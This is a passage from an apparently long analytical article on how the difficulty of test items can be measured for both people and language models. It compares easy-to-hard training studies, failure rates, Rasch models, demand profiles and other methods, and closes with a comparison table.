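Their correlations lend this some support. The highest correlation between Rasch difficulty and a human or text-based measure was 0.56, for answer length in the competition problems of MATH, but answer length had a correlation of −0.28 in MMLU-Pro. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH. However, the MATH items all came from the dataset's top difficulty level, and such a narrow range weakens correlations.

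An item's school grade can be a poor guide to how hard it is for models. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest tenth of its dataset for models, and three large models all got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams was in the easiest tenth. These examples don't show which question people find harder, because a school grade indicates when pupils meet a topic, not how many of them answer the question correctly.

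GSM8K is a useful check on this explanation because the number of steps in its problems does separate easy from hard for models. Llama 2 70B solved more than 60% of the problems with two or three steps, but fewer than 30% of those with six or more. It solved 23.7% of the hard problems after training on easy examples, compared with 28.2% after training on hard ones. As the explanation predicts, easy training did clearly worse than hard training on a dataset where step count measured difficulty relatively well.

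The difficulty measure can't explain everything, though. When Hase and colleagues sorted items by the model-based measure, easy examples still recovered about 70% or more of the gain on the three datasets they tested. That measure used only four models, so it may be noisier than difficulties estimated from thousands of models, but it doesn't depend on human opinion.

The studies also define success differently. Suppose a model scores 40% on hard items without training and 41% after training on either easy or hard items. By Hase and colleagues' formula, easy training recovers 100% of the gain from hard training. Kordi and colleagues look at the gain itself and would call one point limited transfer. This difference apparently matters for ARC, a set of school science questions that both studies used. Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain there from training on any group, so easy training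 was hardly worse than hard training.

The models also had different amounts to learn. Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions. Hase and colleagues' main experiments used Llama 2 70B without such training, so examples could help it simply by showing the format of an answer. In a separate test, trivial examples in the right format raised its accuracy on college questions from 48.8% to 52.7%, while real examples raised it to about 54%. About three quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on the content of the examples, although Hase and colleagues rightly conclude that content matters.

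The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters until it reproduces given answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on simpler tasks improved results on harder ones for every method tried except plain supervised fine-tuning. However, Hase and colleagues also tried a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and still recovered most of the gain on three of their four datasets.

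Label errors are another possible cause. A wrong answer key makes an item look hard, so Kordi and colleagues' hardest groups probably contain more wrong keys than groups chosen by school grade. Training on those keys could make a model worse. Hase and colleagues found that wrong labels can reverse the advantage of training on hard items. When they mislabelled 10% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones, the easy items were the better training set, even for hard questions.

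Hase and colleagues also found that training on easy examples helps less as the gap in difficulty between training and test examples grows, as the table shows for third-grade examples. The two studies therefore agree on the direction of the effect and disagree mainly about its size. Researchers could isolate the effect of the difficulty measure by training the same models in the same way on the same dataset, divided once by human labels and once by Rasch difficulty.

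### Easy for people to mark, hard for AI

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from eight studies in which language models marked schoolchildren's short answers to ten questions. Here the task is marking, and each question counts as one item. Hardy measured an item's difficulty for people by how closely human markers agreed. The agreement score is 1 if two markers always give the same mark and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance, and large differences lower it more than small ones.

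After adjusting for the type and size of the model and several other factors, Hardy found no relation between human agreement on a question and the models' agreement with people. The estimated coefficient was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28. The 890 results contain only ten values of human agreement, one for each question, and the interval is consistent with a modest relation in either direction.

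Of the ten questions, human markers agreed most on the one that Hardy reports was hardest for language models. It asked pupils to name a character trait of Rose, a girl in a story, and support it with a detail. Agreement between human markers was almost perfect, at 0.968, while the best model reached 0.734 and GPT-4 only 0.495. Models often accepted answers such as "frustrated" or "helping", which describe a feeling or an action rather than a lasting trait.

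On another task, the difficulty orders for people and models agree more. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with about 10,000 people per puzzle on the Spelling Bee, a New York Times word game. The correlations between difficulty for people and the models' miss rates ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, people and a model put about 36% to 41% of item pairs in opposite orders, compared with 50% if their difficulties were unrelated. Random error will cause some of these reversals, but they are too common to ignore.

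### Why one number cannot order every item

The problem would remain even with perfect data. Suppose a solver must multiply two ten-digit numbers without pen or paper in one item, and recognise a familiar face in a photograph in another. Most people fail the multiplication and recognise the face at once, while a calculator program does the multiplication instantly but can't recognise anybody.

Now suppose every item has a single difficulty number, d, and that each solver is less likely to succeed on an item with a higher d. Solvers may differ in ability, and their chances of success may fall at different rates. The results for people require

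d(multiplication) > d(face),

while the results for the calculator require

d(face) > d(multiplication).

The two items can't each be harder than the other. Changing the units or testing more solvers doesn't remove the contradiction, because it depends only on the order of the items.

*A One-Parameter Diagnostic Classification Model with Familiar Measurement Properties* (2023) calls the missing property invariant item ordering: the items have the same order of difficulty for every test-taker. The Rasch model assumes this property. Fitting it to people and calculators together will still produce a difficulty estimate for each item, but the order of those estimates will be wrong for one of the two groups.

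A failure rate avoids the contradiction because it describes a population as a whole rather than each solver in it. Among 70 people and 30 calculators, 70% fail the multiplication and 30% fail to recognise the face. Among 30 people and 70 calculators, the figures are reversed. Each rate is correct for its own population, but the first population's rates would mislead anyone choosing a task for a calculator, because multiplication is the "harder" task in that population.

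The argument doesn't rule out a single scale for items of one kind, such as multiplications of different lengths, as long as solvers don't differ in which ones they find harder. But a general method would have to cover faces, multiplication and everything else a test might contain together.

### When solvers learn the answer

An item's difficulty can also change over time for the same group of solvers. Suppose 10% of a class can solve a logic puzzle. Someone then posts the solution online, and a week later 90% can solve it. The puzzle hasn't changed, but most of the class now only has to remember the solution they read.

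*From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) tries to separate intrinsic from effective difficulty in programming exams. Intrinsic difficulty depends mainly on features of the problem, such as the algorithm required and the number of special cases. Effective difficulty also depends on the circumstances of the exam, including whether students had already seen the problem or practised on similar ones. An AI model rates the problem from its text and a reference answer, without being told whether it came from a published collection. If students do much better than expected from the rating, they may have seen the problem before.

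They may also do better because the rating is wrong. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, models' difficulty estimates agreed more with one another than with students' results, so a second AI reviewer might well repeat the first one's mistake. Records of which problems were public would be better evidence of exposure.

There is also no clear line between prior exposure and ordinary education. A student who has seen the exact question has clearly been exposed to it, but practising the same problem with different numbers or learning the general method in class also makes the item easier. To define difficulty "without prior exposure", an evaluator has to decide which earlier learning counts as exposure, which amounts to choosing a population of test-takers.

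Evaluators often don't know what an AI model has learned. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues could rule out that their test questions appeared in the models' training data.

### Items beyond every solver

Failure rates and working times can't rank items that nobody has solved, and a more elaborate statistical model can underestimate their difficulty. Kordi and colleagues tried a four-parameter model, which adds an upper limit on even the strongest solver's chance of success. It put questions that no AI model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale, because a very low upper limit explains the failures as well as high difficulty does. They used the Rasch model instead, which puts unsolved items at the hard end but still can't rank them against each other.

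A judge can rate an unsolved item, and a mathematician can sometimes define its complexity. However, these estimates rely on a pattern observed in items that existing solvers could solve. Those items are not a random sample, so the pattern may not hold for unsolved ones.

Even if somebody solves the item, the estimate of its difficulty is still hard to check. If the first solution took fifty years, the item may have been hard, or few people may have worked on it. Once the solution is public, later solvers can learn it, so their results no longer measure the difficulty the first solver faced.

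### Is difficulty relative or intrinsic?

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from these problems. Kordi and colleagues call difficulty "inherently relative, subjective, and language model-dependent". On this view, an item has one difficulty for twelve-year-olds and another for a given set of language models, but there is no fact about how hard it is independently of who or what is tested.

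The crossing example is consistent with this position, because multiplication can be harder for people while recognising the face is harder for calculators. Difficulty can depend on the solver without being arbitrary, just as a journey time depends on the starting point and the means of transport but can still be measured. Difficulty estimates can also apply to new solvers of a similar kind. In Kordi and colleagues' study, newer models whose results weren't used in the estimates also did worse on each successively harder group of items.

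When difficulty is measured by a population's success rate, the result depends on which solvers the population includes. If it includes both people and calculators, a single difficulty score per item will put the items in the wrong order for some solvers. The evaluator can divide the population into smaller groups to avoid this, but people differ from one another, and so do models. If the evaluator keeps dividing, each group eventually contains one solver. An item's difficulty is then that solver's own success rate, which is no use for judging the same solver.

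The rival position is that an item has demands of its own, but one number is too few to describe them. ADeLe's profiles are based on this idea. Suppose multiplication has an arithmetic demand of 5 and a visual demand of 0, while recognising the face has demands of 0 and 3. A person has an arithmetic ability of 2 and a visual ability of 5, and a calculator has abilities of 5 and 0. If solvers succeed when they meet every demand, the profiles correctly predict all four results, and each item's numbers stay the same whoever attempts it.

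Work on differential item functioning offers some support for this. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of detection methods, explains that an item can appear harder for one of two equally able groups because the groups were matched on too few abilities. A model with several abilities may remove the difference. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) likewise lists more than one ability being present as a typical reason that a single difficulty value fails to hold for all test-takers.

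But we can't tell from a profile which of the two items is harder. If all the skills are weighted equally, multiplication is harder, with a total of 5 against 3, but if visual skill counts double, the face is harder, with 6 against 5. As with ADeLe's ratings, the right weights depend on the solver, so a single ranking would again depend on the solver, which the profile was supposed to avoid.

The profile position also needs a limit on the number of scales. Whenever one item is harder than another for one solver but easier for a second solver, a supporter can add a scale on which the two items differ. With one scale for every item, the profiles could describe any set of results but would predict nothing about a new item. For example, a rubric based on what people find hard would presumably give Hardy's question about Rose a low demand, yet models did badly on it. A new scale for distinguishing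 lasting traits from passing moods would fit this result, but it would explain little unless it also predicted the models' failures on other questions.

Profiles make one prediction that researchers could test without choosing weights. If item X demands at least as much as item Y on every scale, no solver should find X easier than Y. If a solver did better on X too consistently for luck to explain, the profile would have missed something. The more pairs of items for which the prediction holds with new solvers, the stronger the case that the demands belong to the items.

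The crossing example shows only that no single number can order all items for all solvers, and neither position claims that one can. An evaluator can therefore use population-based difficulties or profiles without settling whether intrinsic difficulty exists. Each approach works only if a manageable number of populations or scales is enough, which researchers have to find out from data.

### The methods compared

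The table shows how well each of the main methods meets the five requirements for a good measure. "Partly" means a method meets the requirement only for some items or under a condition that may not hold.

| Method | Independent of the tested solver | Means the same for people and AI | Covers unsolved items | Separates missing information from computation | Unaffected by label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
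| Self-assessment | No: the solver supplies the rating | No: each solver has its own scale | Partly: gives a rating that nobody can check | No: either can lower confidence | Yes: needs no answer key |
| Outside judges, human or AI | Yes, if the judge isn't taking the test | No: judges mostly estimate difficulty for people, often poorly | Partly: gives a rating that nobody can check | No: one rating combines both | Partly: a judge who relies on a wrong key may be misled |
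| Failure rates and item response theory | Yes, if other solvers set the values | No: groups can reverse the order of items | No: all unsolved items look alike | No: solvers fail in both cases | No: right answers count as failures |
| Working time | Yes, if other solvers are timed | No: some slow tasks for people are easy for AI | No: nobody has finished them | No: time spent finding facts counts like time spent calculating | No: a faulty grader rejects successful attempts |
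| Demand rubrics | Yes, if the annotator isn't taking the test | Partly: the ratings are shared, but the levels are based on people | Partly: the hardest items share the top level | Partly: knowledge and reasoning have separate scales, but no scale shows whether the item determines an answer | Yes: rating the demands needs no answer key |
| Predictors trained on past results | Yes, if the tested solver's results are left out | No: they learn what was hard for past solvers | Partly: they extrapolate from solved items | No: past failures had both causes | No: they learn from mislabelled items |
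| Mathematical complexity | Yes | Partly: the score is shared, but the choice of language can favour some solvers | Partly: defined for formal problems, but often impractical to calculate | No: a short stored answer scores low in both cases | Partly: a formal solver can expose a wrong key, but a score based on the key inherits its error |
| V-usable information | Yes, if other models supply the values | No: it depends on the family of models | No: it needs the right answer | No: a score of zero can have either cause | No: a wrong key makes an item look very hard |
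| Experiments with added information or computation | Yes, if other solvers take part | Partly: both can take part, but may need different help | No: if nobody succeeds, there is nothing to compare | Partly: a hint may supply a missing fact or save a calculation | No: a wrong key can look like a missing fact or a very long calculation |
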